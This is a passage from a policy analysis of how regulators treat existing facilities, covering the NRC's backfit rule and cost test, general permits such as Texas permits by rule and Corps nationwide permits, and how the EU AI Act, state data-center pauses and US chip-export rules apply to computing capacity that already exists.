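| Value at $5,200 each | $5.2 million |
| Value after discounting at 3 percent a year | $3.9 million |
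| Value after discounting at 7 percent a year | $2.8 million |
| Cost of the retrofit | $8 million |

The retrofit fails the cost test even without discounting, which gives less weight to later benefits. To break even, it would have to avert about 77 person-rem a year without discounting and about 145 at the 7 percent discount rate. The NRC could still order it if existing rules already required it or the reactor needed it for adequate protection.

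UCS made a good point in its first lawsuit when it objected that the 1985 rule left out the money saved by preventing an accident. Suppose the accident would also destroy $15 billion of property, including the reactor. Reducing the yearly chance of the accident by 1 in 100,000 is then worth another $150,000 a year, or $3 million over 20 years. The total benefit rises to $8.2 million, so the retrofit just passes, although it would still fail after discounting. The NRC's later analyses do list property damage, on and off the site, among the harms a backfit can prevent.

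### After Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and fuel melted in three of its reactors. The NRC issued three orders to American reactor owners a year later and another in 2013. The NRC's *List of Regulatory Actions That Rely Upon the Qualitative Consideration of Factors* gives the legal ground for each order.

| Order | What owners had to provide | Legal ground |
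|---|---|---|
| Mitigation strategies, 2012 | Equipment and plans to keep fuel cool after an extreme natural event | Adequate protection |
| Hardened vents, 2012 | Reliable pipes for releasing pressure, at older boiling-water reactors | Adequate protection |
| Fuel pool instruments, 2012 | Gauges for the water level above used fuel | Exemption from the backfit rule |
| Severe-accident vents, 2013 | Vents that still work after fuel has melted | Substantial increase in safety that justifies its cost |

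The order requiring pool instruments has the oddest legal basis. The NRC considered the instruments a significant safety improvement, but it exempted the order from the backfit rule instead of classifying them as necessary for adequate protection or putting them through the cost test. The rule, Section 50.109, contains no such exception, so the commissioners, the presidential appointees who head the agency, were waiving a limit the agency had set for itself. They had done the same in 2009 for part of a rule on aircraft crashes.

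The vents show that the legal basis for a requirement can change as the requirement becomes more demanding. The NRC treated a vent that helps operators prevent a meltdown as a matter of adequate protection. Requiring the vent to work during a meltdown had to pass the cost test. The quantified costs exceeded the quantified benefits by $50 million to $77 million at one type of reactor and by $45 million to $100 million at another. The NRC ordered it anyway because of benefits that the staff had not put in dollars, including better control of explosive hydrogen and defense in depth, the principle of having several independent layers of protection.

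In November 2012 the staff went further and recommended filters that would trap most of the radioactive material before it left the vents, at about $15 million per reactor. The quantified benefits again fell short of the costs, and the staff again cited defense in depth. This time the commissioners refused. In March 2013 they chose unfiltered severe-accident vents and told the staff to study filtering as a possible regulation, an effort they ended in 2015.

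The commissioners accepted this kind of argument for the vents but rejected it for the filters. Filters cost more, and the commissioners could reasonably think that they added less safety. But the cost test did not settle either decision, since both measures failed it when only quantified costs and benefits were counted.

### Can the regulator correct its own approval?

The exception for changes that existing rules already require becomes harder to apply when the regulator changes its mind about what those rules require. In October 2015, NRC staff told Exelon, then the country's largest reactor operator, that its Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois did not comply with existing rules. The staff worried that if the emergency cooling system started by mistake, it could push water through valves designed for steam. The valves might then stick open and turn a minor fault into a serious leak.

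The NRC had accepted Exelon's analysis of the same valves in 2001 and 2004. The staff now thought those approvals had been wrong and that correcting them required no cost test. Exelon appealed and lost, then appealed again to the agency's top staff official, Victor McCree, who ruled for the company in September 2016. A review panel had concluded that the earlier approvals were reasonable by the standards of their time. The staff were therefore changing their position rather than correcting a mistake, so they could not use the compliance exception to impose the change.

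The ruling protects owners who did what the regulator told them was enough. It also makes early approvals harder to revise, which is a problem for a regulator whose field is changing quickly. Suppose an agency accepts a data center's shutdown procedure in 2027 and decides in 2030, after learning more, that the procedure is too weak. Under the reasoning in Exelon's appeal, the agency would have to justify the stronger procedure as a new requirement, unless it could show that the original approval was a mistake when it was made or that adequate protection required the stronger procedure.

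### What could replace the person-rem for AI?

The person-rem is useful because scientists have studied how radiation affects cancer rates and engineers can estimate how often pumps and valves fail. An AI regulator has much less evidence for estimating the chance that someone steals a model's weights or that an operator cannot stop a dangerous training run, and there is no agreed unit of AI risk.

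The NRC has the same difficulty with sabotage, because attacks on nuclear plants are too rare to give useful statistics. One solution has been to approve rules without putting a dollar value on their benefits. In 2009, for example, the NRC adopted new security requirements for reactors, including protection against cyberattacks, which its staff estimated would have a net cost of $590 million to $857 million. The NRC found that the part of the rule subject to the cost test passed, citing "added assurance" that the risk of a radioactive release was low. A 2008 rule on workers' fitness for duty, which covers matters such as drug testing and fatigue, passed in the same way at a net cost of $445 million to $694 million.

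The NRC has also avoided the cost test by treating security as a matter of adequate protection. It did this in 2007, when it redefined the attack that certain nuclear facilities must be able to withstand and explicitly included cyberattacks.

In 2017 the staff combined the approaches in a proposal for cybersecurity at eight facilities that process uranium or make nuclear fuel, one of which was still under construction. These facilities have their own backfit rule, which closely resembles the one for reactors. Existing orders required them to address computer vulnerabilities "as necessary" but gave little detail. NRC's *Draft Backfit Analysis and Documented Evaluation for Proposed Rule* (2017) treats measures against the defined attack, and measures to protect classified information, as necessary for adequate protection. The staff applied the cost test to the remaining provisions.

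For those provisions, the staff estimated the harm avoided by preventing one incident and how often incidents would have to happen for the rule to be worth its cost. They limited the cost by requiring controls only for digital equipment that had no other safeguard and whose compromise could cause serious harm. The proposal never became a final rule.

An AI regulator could use the same break-even method. Suppose better protection for model weights costs $60 million and lasts ten years.

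| Harm if the weights are stolen | Cut in the yearly chance of theft needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 6 in 1,000 |
| $10 billion | 6 in 10,000 |
| $100 billion | 6 in 100,000 |

The regulator would only need to judge whether the retrofit would plausibly reduce the chance of theft by more than the break-even amount, without knowing the exact chance. But the result depends heavily on the estimate of harm, and a company and a regulator could easily disagree about that by a factor of 100. The regulator would also have to decide whether to count any harm to people in other countries.

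Measures of performance are easier to agree on. A regulator could estimate how long a skilled team would need to steal a model's weights, or time how quickly an operator can halt a training run. If one retrofit adds 100 hours to a thief's work for $2 million and another adds 100 hours for $20 million, the first is the better value. But the regulator cannot tell from the hours alone whether either retrofit is worth the money. Training compute has a similar weakness, since it measures the size of a run and only loosely indicates how much harm the model could do.

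The cost test would therefore constrain an AI regulator less predictably than it constrains the NRC on radiation. An AI regulator that could rely on unquantified benefits could justify almost any retrofit, while one that could not might justify very few. The definition of adequate protection would matter much more. The Atomic Energy Act gave the NRC an adequate protection standard and a duty to enforce it, but Congress has set no minimum level of protection for AI facilities.

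### Is the cost test a good idea?

The industry's main argument is that a reactor owner invests for decades and cannot plan if each new reviewer can ask for something different. The record before 1985 supports this, since the regulator's staff imposed changes without analyzing them, and some of the changes made plants worse. Installing a device of little value also takes engineers away from more important fixes.

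Owners still complained after the new rule. In surveys from 1989 and 1990, they told the NRC that its staff treated optional measures as requirements and gave too little thought to cost and scheduling. Allison and colleagues report that some owners also worried the agency would see them as uncooperative if they appealed. The right to appeal is less useful when the same agency grades the owner's performance, so the NRC proposed changing its grading system.

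UCS argued that the cost test has a "built-in bias" because it lets cost dominate the decision. It also thought the NRC relied too much on probabilistic risk assessment, a method that estimates the chance of an accident by combining the chances of many individual failures. Finally, it objected to the 1986 procedures, which let owners appeal at each stage of a decision about their own plant but gave the public no opportunity to comment.

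The complaint about participation is the most persuasive, because people who live near a reactor have as much at stake when an upgrade is rejected as its owner has when one is approved. The claim of bias is harder to judge. The NRC has often ordered upgrades whose measurable benefits fell short of their costs, and after Fukushima it ordered the most urgent ones without a cost test. But the staff must justify every upgrade that doesn't fall under an exception, while nobody has to justify leaving a plant as it is.

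The presidential commission's 1979 complaint also still partly applies. Section 50.109 governs what happens once someone proposes an upgrade, but unlike the regular safety reviews common in Europe, it does not require the NRC to look for upgrades that old plants need. The NRC studies accidents and research findings to identify them, but the backfit rule sets no schedule for this work.

### The proposals of 2026

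The NRC is now loosening several of its rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to overhaul its regulations, partly to speed up reactor construction. The order told the agency to set stricter limits on when it may require design changes during construction.

On July 1, 2026, the NRC proposed an overhaul of its reactor licensing rules. The agency can currently order changes to a certified design, one that it has approved in advance for use at many sites, to make reactors of that design more alike. The proposal would remove this ground for ordering changes, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. It would also let renewed operating licenses run for up to 40 years instead of 20. NRC officials said the whole package could save the agency and the industry as much as $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*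 (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

In 1981 the NRC created a committee to check new demands on reactor owners, known as backfits. The committee reviewed and fully endorsed the change to certified designs, which would reduce the agency's power to make such demands. This was the committee's only complex review between June 2025 and May 2026, according to King (2026) in *Annual Report on the Review Activities of the Committee*.

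A separate proposal from September 2026 (docket number NRC-2025-1138) bears more directly on old reactors. One of its ten main changes would "update how the NRC establishes new or revised requirements for existing facilities", as gHale (2026) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*. The backfit rule governs how the NRC does this. Given the president's order and the July proposal, the update is more likely to make new requirements harder to impose than easier.

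The White House office that reviews federal regulations received the September proposal on July 17, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *OIRA Tracker Fact Sheet* (2026). After publishing the proposal, the NRC gave the public 30 days to comment. NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), a schedule from February, lists a final rule for November 23, 2026. But the proposal came out about four months after the early May date in that schedule, so the final rule will probably slip into 2027.

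The NRC has considerable freedom to change the backfit rule. It could require a larger increase in safety before ordering an upgrade, require staff to state benefits in dollars, or narrow the compliance exception further. But it cannot consider cost in decisions about adequate protection, because the 1987 ruling rests on the Atomic Energy Act, which only Congress can amend.

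## What changes when permission comes from a general rule instead of an individual permit?

The NRC licenses each reactor individually, so every backfit dispute starts from an official approval of that plant. For many air and water permits in the United States, an agency publishes conditions in advance and lets anyone who meets them go ahead, without approving each one. A company that relies on such a general rule has a weaker claim to a vested right, but the regulator may not know that the company is using the rule.

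### How a general permission works

Texas keeps its air permits by rule in Chapter 106 of Title 30 of its administrative code. *Voluntary permitting of grandfathered facilities* (House Research Organization, 1999), a bill analysis written for the Texas House of Representatives, gives small animal-feeding operations and some mining as examples of activities permitted this way. Operators had to meet standard conditions but did not have to notify the regulator. Under the bill, the regulator could not issue permits by rule for plants that federal law treats as major polluters.

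A data center's backup generators can qualify under section 106.511, which covers emergency and standby engines that run for no more than a tenth of the main equipment's normal hours. For a data center that runs all year, the limit is 876 hours a year. The operator checks its own engines against the conditions and does not wait for approval. A very large fleet of generators needs another kind of permit, because Chapter 106 generally caps the nitrogen oxides from one site at 250 tons a year. Gas turbines that supply a data center's main power run for too many hours to qualify as standby equipment.

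The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers uses nationwide permits for work that fills streams or wetlands. An individual permit covers one project, while a nationwide permit gives standing permission for every activity that fits its description, as the law firm Mitchell Williams explains in *Nationwide Permits/Clean Water Act* (2026). The Clean Water Act allows nationwide permits only for activities that do minimal harm and limits each permit to five years.

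Some nationwide permits require notice. A developer who wants to fill up to half an acre of wetland for a commercial building must notify the Corps first, and can generally start work if the Corps has not responded within 45 days.

### What happens to existing users when the rule changes?

The answer depends mostly on how the agency wrote the rule.

| Permission | What changes | Effect on existing users |
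|---|---|---|
| Texas permit by rule | The state adopts a new version | They stay under the old version |
| Texas standard permit, a general permit with more detailed conditions | The state repeals and replaces it | They keep their coverage only until a registration date |
| Corps nationwide permit | It expires after five years | Unfinished work gets up to one more year; finished work stays lawful |

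In Texas, a permit by rule covers only facilities whose construction began on or after the date the permit took effect, according to the Texas Administrative Code's *Applicability* provision. A stricter version therefore does not apply to facilities built earlier. Under the code's *References to Standard Exemptions and Exemptions from Permitting* (1999), facilities that used an older set of permissions, called standard exemptions, also keep their authorization, even if they are altered, as long as they still meet the old conditions. The code's *Types of Standard Permits*, by contrast, ends the old coverage on a fixed date.

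In January 2026 the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers reissued 56 nationwide permits, added one and dropped one, and the new set runs from March 15, 2026 to March 15, 2031, according to its *Announcing Reissuance of the Nationwide Permits (NWPs)* (2026). A developer who was already building under an old permit, or had a contract to start before March 14, 2026, has until March 14, 2027 to finish. Everyone else needs authorization under a new permit, according to the consulting firm Wetland Studies and Solutions (2026). Under the Corps' regulations, work that a developer finished under an old permit remains lawful, so a completed stream crossing can stay in place.

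Expiry would affect AI training more than construction, because a developer finishes a building once but keeps starting new training runs. Suppose a state lets any data center do large training runs if the operator tests its shutdown system once a year, and in 2030 the state changes the requirement to every three months. If the state has copied the wording of the Texas permits by rule, the operator of a data center whose construction began in 2028 can keep testing once a year for as long as the building stands. If the permission instead covers each training run and expires every five years, every operator must follow the new schedule for any run it starts after the expiry date.

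Expiry can also harm users who have done nothing wrong, because they all lose their permission at once if the agency fails to renew a permit on time. A court ruling can have the same effect. In April 2020 a federal judge in Montana barred the Corps from using the nationwide permit that covers pipelines and other utility lines, because the Corps had not consulted wildlife agencies before renewing it. The ruling threatened projects across the country until the U.S. Supreme Court suspended most of it that July. The 2026 permits could also face legal trouble over endangered species, according to SPR Law's *Army Corps Reissues and Modifies Nationwide Permits, Adding One New Permit* (2026).

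### Data centers under the nationwide permits

A regular expiry date makes an agency reconsider its rules, but the agency may loosen them. In June 2025, the Army Corps of Engineers proposed a package renewing its nationwide permits. A month later, President Trump told the Army in an executive order on data center permitting to review whether large data center projects needed a nationwide permit of their own. The final package explicitly makes data centers eligible, according to Troutman's *US Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Package* (2026). Its only new permit is for fish passage, so data centers fall under existing categories.

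The environmental group NRDC, in *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands*, calls this a "new shortcut for data centers" and objects that the Corps provides minimal oversight of such permits. The half-acre limit on commercial buildings partly addresses that objection, but it does not limit the combined effect of many small fills.

Whether permission comes from a general rule or an individual permit matters little for AI safety rules. A nationwide permit lets a developer put soil in a wetland, but it doesn't cover operating what is built there. A data center built under the 2026 permits will probably no longer need them by 2031.

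### xAI's turbines

A company that decides for itself whether a general exemption covers its equipment can be wrong. In 2024 xAI began powering its Colossus data center in Memphis with portable gas turbines. The county health department said such turbines needed no air permit if they stayed less than a year. Residents and environmental groups disputed this, and in July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines.

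The same question then reached a federal court in Mississippi in a case about a Southaven plant that powers a second data center, Colossus 2. Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the plant's turbines would be exempt. It considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI and a subsidiary had installed turbines without permits between August and December 2025 and that the plant had at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts.

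According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case on October 30, 2026, and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources. xAI argued that it had relied on the state's view. Brown accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" the company of that view but held that the view did not bind the court. She applied the federal rules that Mississippi had adopted in its air plan.

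The ruling leaves open what xAI owes. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for one violation lasting a year. xAI can still argue that the state's advice should reduce any penalty. The size of the harm is also in dispute. The NAACP estimates in its complaint that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, while Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives an alleged figure of over 5,000.

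Written assurances from officials helped the developer in Chatham County, North Carolina, but they did not get the suit against xAI dismissed. The Chatham County officials had issued a numbered document for the developer's project, while Mississippi's regulator had only given its opinion of what a general rule meant. The Clean Air Act lets private citizens ask a court to interpret the rule for itself. On October 19, Brown rejected the Justice Department's attempt to have the suit dismissed on constitutional grounds (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*).

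Future projects may still get the exemption if the EPA goes ahead with its idea of treating some portable turbines as mobile equipment, because that would change the federal rules that Brown applied.

### How Texas ended its exemption for old plants

Texas began requiring air permits for new and modified plants in 1971 but exempted existing plants. By the late 1990s, industrial plants in the state emitted about 2.48 million tons of pollutants a year. Exempt plants accounted for more than 900,000 tons, or roughly 36 percent, according to figures from the advocacy group Public Citizen in The Austin Chronicle (1999). The Texas Observer (1998) reported that Neil Carman of the Sierra Club reviewed the state's top 1,000 facilities and found that nearly 500 had neither a permit nor a standard exemption.

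Legislators first asked owners to volunteer, and a 1997 act led to a program under which companies promised to seek permits for their exempt plants. By May 1999, the participating plants emitted about 577,000 tons a year, or 63 percent of exempt emissions. But the 28 companies that estimated their cuts expected to reduce their actual emissions by only a little over 10 percent. After the program's first year, the Environmental Defense Fund found that only three plants had made significant cuts, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Voluntary Evasion*.

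In 1999 the legislature passed Senate Bill 766, which offered owners an easier permit if they applied by the end of August 2001. A plant's pollution controls only had to be as good as those the state had required ten years earlier, allowing for the plant's age. Supporters thought owners would apply because a later legislature might repeal the exemption and leave them with much stricter terms. Opponents complained that the bill set no end date for the exemption and that owners might see no reason to volunteer.

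A separate 1999 provision, *Emissions Reductions of "Grandfathered Facilities"*, set a firmer requirement for power plants. Starting in May 2003, the state's exempt plants had to cut their combined nitrogen oxide emissions to half the 1997 level.

In 2001 the legislature ended the exemption for other plants and required every owner to apply for a permit, qualify for a permit by rule or give notice of a shutdown. EPA's *Approval and Promulgation of Air Quality Implementation Plans; Texas* (2013) and section 382.05181 of the Texas Health and Safety Code set out the terms.

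| Requirement | East Texas | West Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Apply, qualify for a permit by rule or give notice of shutdown | September 1, 2003 | September 1, 2004 |
| Finish installing controls that the permit requires, or stop emitting | March 1, 2007 | March 1, 2008 |
| Cut hourly nitrogen oxides from pipeline engines | At least 50 percent | Up to 20 percent |

Owners of other plants could generally get a permit with ten-year-old technology, as under the voluntary law. Owners still waiting for a permit a year after submitting a complete application could ask for one extension of up to 12 months to install the controls, according to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Control of Air Pollution by Permits for New Construction or Modification* (2017).

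The deadlines seem to have worked. Texas repealed the program's rules in 2021 because every facility they covered had either obtained an authorization or filed a shutdown notice, according to state records that the EPA reviewed in *Air Plan Approval; Texas; Updates to Public Notice and Procedural Rules* (2023). The EPA's notice does not give the number of plants or the tons of pollution they cut, so the law's effect on air pollution is much less certain than its effect on permitting. Still, Texas ended a thirty-year exemption in about seven years by giving owners a deadline and three ways to comply.

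### Weaker rights and missing records

A general rule gives its users little basis for a vested right, because a company that reads a regulation and decides it qualifies holds no permit or approval for its particular project. In *New York Central Railroad v. White* (1917), the U.S. Supreme Court said that nobody has a vested interest in a rule of law staying unchanged for their benefit. Users of a federal rule still have the reliance argument from *DHS v. Regents*, but an agency can answer it by explaining its decision. Users of Texas permits by rule are safer only because the state chose to protect them in the text.

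A general rule can leave the regulator without a list of the people using it. A 2023 Texas law requires anyone who holds a permit with no end date to tell the state each year whether the activity is still going on, with the first report due by the end of 2024. The duty applies to registered permits by rule, according to Klamar, Ideris and Ragsdale (2024), consultants who advise companies on air permits. An operator who never had to register a permit by rule can still remain unknown to the state.

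A regulator without a list of the facilities relying on a general rule cannot notify them of a change or choose which ones to inspect. It also cannot easily estimate the cost of a stricter rule if it does not know whether 20 facilities or 200 rely on the old one. Texas had an advantage when it ended the exemption for pre-1971 plants, because those plants already had to report their emissions and pay a fee of $26 a ton.

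Registration can solve most of this without giving users a stronger legal claim if the agency only records the notice. If the agency answers each notice with a letter confirming that the project qualifies, it begins to recreate the individual permit, much as Chatham County's officials did with their zoning interpretation.

Large data centers are easier to find than feedlots because each one needs a huge supply of power. But while an electric utility can tell a regulator that a site draws 200 megawatts, it can't tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. If a government allowed training runs by general rule without requiring operators to register, it could know where every large facility was and still not know which of them a stricter rule would affect.

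## How do current and proposed AI rules treat computing capacity that already exists?

Rules on building data centers or shipping AI chips mostly do not apply to existing capacity, while rules on the conduct of AI companies cover both their old and new facilities. The table lists exemptions first, then grace periods, then rules that apply immediately, and finally a Montana law that protects computing from regulation.

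| Rule | Treatment of what already exists | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Exempt until significantly redesigned | In force; duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| New York Executive Order 62 | Running data centers and complete applications exempt; expansions paused | In force |
| Chip Security Act | Chips abroad exempt until someone re-exports or transfers them | Pending in Congress |
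| Maine LD 307 | No exemption for a project with several permits | Vetoed |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Two years to comply | Grace period ends in August 2027 |
| Withdrawal of chipmakers' export authorizations | About four months' notice | Complete since the end of 2025 |
| US rule on remote access to chips | Depends on a data center's customers, not its age | In force since November 19 |
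| California SB 53 | Applies to the company, wherever it computes | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Applies to the company, wherever it computes | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| White House accord | Applies to the companies that signed | Voluntary |
| Montana SB 212 | Protects old and new computing from restrictions | In force |

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and models, not the data centers that run them. Article 111 exempts high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, if they reached the market before the act's duties for them begin. A system loses the exemption if its design changes significantly, much as old coal plants lose theirs when they are modified.

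The "significant change" trigger could be just as hard to apply. The act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the act defines partly as a change the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment. High-risk systems must pass this assessment before sale, but an exempt system may never have had one, so regulators may have no baseline for judging an update.

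The EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Duties for systems used in fields such as employment and education now begin on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. Duties for systems built into regulated products begin on August 2, 2028. The delay enlarges the exempt group, because systems that reach the market in the extra months can also qualify.

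Under the amendment, copies of an existing system qualify only if the provider lawfully placed at least one unit of the same type and model on the market before the start date, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A company that sells a résumé-screening system to one employer in November 2027 could apparently keep selling the same model to hundreds of other employers in 2029 without taking on the new duties. The Clean Air Act was stricter, since a utility could not build a copy of an old boiler and claim the old boiler's exemption.

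Under the 2024 text, the exemption ends for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the systems never change. Revesz and Lienke wished Congress had set a similar deadline for old power plants.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, get a grace period instead of an exemption. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines excuse them from retraining an old model where they cannot undo past actions or where doing so would be disproportionately burdensome. The EU's approach therefore resembles *Landgraf*'s in regulating what providers do from now on and largely leaving completed training runs alone.

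Providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video had much less time. If their systems were on the market before August 2, 2026, they had until December 2 to start marking the output as artificial, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The act's outright bans contain no exemption for older systems, just as old reactors are not exempt from the requirement of adequate protection. New bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, also took effect on December 2.

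### Statewide data center pauses

New York's Executive Order 62, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on July 14, 2026, created the first statewide pause on large data centers. It tells the state's environmental department to hold "in abeyance" applications for discretionary permits to build or expand data centers that can draw 50 megawatts or more. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) lists what escapes:

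- applications that the department had determined to be complete before July 14;
- permits that officials must grant to anyone who meets fixed conditions, including coverage under existing general water permits;
- approvals from local governments;
- facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

A running data center can continue operating, because the order pauses only permits for construction and expansion. Like the zoning rule for nonconforming uses, the order limits expansion, but only when the owner needs a new state permit. If an owner can install more powerful chips in an existing hall without a new environmental permit, the department has no application to pause.

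The exemption for complete applications probably protects some developers who have no vested right, because New York courts have traditionally required both a valid permit and substantial construction for one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists several open legal questions, including whether the order also applies to developers who do have vested rights. The firm also notes that the order sets no deadline for the environmental study that must be finished before the pause ends. A developer with an incomplete application therefore cannot know how long it will wait. Davis Polk suggests that clients in this position consider shrinking their projects below 50 megawatts, much as VoltaGrid kept its Texas air permit under a threshold.

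On June 4 the legislature passed a bill for a wider pause, which would stop state permits for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more for one year. Hochul issued her order instead of acting on the bill, which had not reached her desk by December 2, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*.

Maine's LD 307 would have stopped state and local permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 1, 2027. Legislators had tried to add an exemption process aimed at projects in the towns of Jay and Sanford, according to Maine Morning Star's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026), but the final bill did not exempt the Jay project. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026, because of the missing exemption.

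The $550 million project in Jay would reuse the site of a paper mill that closed in 2023. In a letter to legislators, Mills wrote that the project was "under contract" and held "several permits" (Maine Governor's Office, 2026). She expected it to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. She called a moratorium "appropriate" and wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had included the exemption.

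Under the usual test, a contract and a few permits without substantial construction would probably not have given the Jay developers a vested right, so Maine could have stopped the project lawfully. The governor's objection protected it better than the law of vested rights would have. The bill's supporters had a reason to resist an exemption, since exempting one popular project invites other developers to ask for the same. But the veto left Maine with no pause. The legislature failed to override it, and Mills instead created an advisory council and signed a law that bars data centers from state business development tax incentives, according to McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation*, a law firm's survey of the states.

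Governors elsewhere have changed the terms for projects already in progress. In August 2026, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania removed every data center project from the state's fast-track permit program, including those already admitted. His order also set new conditions on energy, water and hiring for projects above 25 megawatts. Developers still awaiting final approval of a sales-tax-style equipment exemption must now meet those conditions to get it. The order did not cancel permits, but developers had been counting on the faster procedure and the tax benefit, neither of which is the kind of approval that normally vests. The law firm McGuireWoods warns clients that they can no longer rely on earlier assurances.

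Also in August, Texas paused new grid connections for data centers while officials audit them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced bills to halt construction of new data centers nationwide until the government completes impact studies.

Most local moratoria do not specify how they apply to existing facilities. In *Moratorium Nation*, Bommarito (2026) analyzed 348 moratorium texts, most covering data centers but some covering solar, wind and battery projects, and found that 77 percent contained no exemptions. The lack of an exemption does not necessarily threaten existing facilities, because a ban on accepting new applications does not affect a building that already has its approvals. But owners of partly approved projects must then rely on state vesting law, as the developer in Chatham County did. Bommarito advises local officials to exempt,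 at a minimum, existing operations, projects with approved permits, and applications that were substantially complete.

### Chips that are already abroad

The Chip Security Act would make exporters prove that advanced AI chips have not ended up in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Representative Bill Huizenga offered the bill in June as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). His text would require a security mechanism on a chip once it has been "exported, reexported, or in-country-transferred". The mechanism could be a software location check, an on-site inspection, or a regular statement from a trusted American company that all the chips are accounted for.

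The requirement is triggered by an event, so a chip that has been in a Malaysian data center since 2025 would not need a mechanism as long as nothing about it changed. Moving it to another country would be a re-export. The amendment takes its definition of an in-country transfer from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which includes any change in a chip's end use or end user within the same country. Selling the chip to another company in Malaysia would clearly count. It is much less clear whether renting it to a new customer over the internet would, since the chip would stay in place under the same owner.

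To carry out the requirements, the Commerce Department could verify the ownership and location of a chip that "has been exported", even if the chip never moves again, and could keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. On its face, that wording includes chips exported before the bill became law. An exporter could object that the department can use this power only to enforce the new requirements, which do not yet apply to its old chips. If the department won that argument, it could inspect existing chips even though they would not have to carry a mechanism.

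The bill does not direct the department to apply any requirement to chips in the United States, or to require a "kill switch" or a location check that needs physical changes to a chip. These limits apply to what the bill orders, and the text separately preserves the department's other enforcement powers. For the data center approved in 2024, however, the bill would change nothing unless the owner sent its chips abroad.

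The timetable would also let many more chips be exported without a mechanism. The department would have a year after enactment to issue its first final rule. It would have two years after enactment to assess whether stronger mechanisms were needed, and then up to two more years to require them. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, chips could be exported under the old rules until late 2027, and stronger mechanisms from that first assessment might not be mandatory until late 2030. Even then, they would apply to a chip only at its next export or transfer.

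The bill has wide support but is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that the leaders' package of changes to the Senate defense bill would include it and two other bills on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The House passed its own defense bill 219–206 that month, while the Senate's stalled, according to MeriTalk.

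Lawmakers thought the chip bills were more likely to pass after a November scandal involving the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for the bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the bills pass at up to 65 percent in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

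### Export permissions that the government can withdraw

The Commerce Department can change the terms for foreign customers without new legislation. Since November 19, 2026, a federal rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them.

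The rule depends on whom a data center serves, so opening early does not exempt an operator. At the least, an old facility with large Chinese customers faces the license requirement when it orders more chips. The department's chip rules often contain a savings clause, which lets some transactions finish under the old rules, but the protection is usually narrow. The clause in its October 2022 chip rule covered shipments already on their way, and an operator could not use a clause like that to keep serving a customer for years.

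A standing permission can end quickly, as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC learned in 2025. Their chip factories in China depend on American equipment, and the Commerce Department had approved them as "validated end-users", which let them receive that equipment without a license for each shipment. In 2024 the department created a similar status for foreign data centers that buy AI chips.

At the end of August 2025, the U.S. Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the open-ended authorizations of Samsung and SK Hynix, and it soon did the same for TSMC's factory in Nanjing. All three lost their status on December 31, 2025. The department said it intended to license the companies to keep running their existing factories but not to expand capacity or upgrade the technology, terms very like those of a nonconforming use. The companies then received annual licenses for 2026, which the government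 must decide each year whether to renew.

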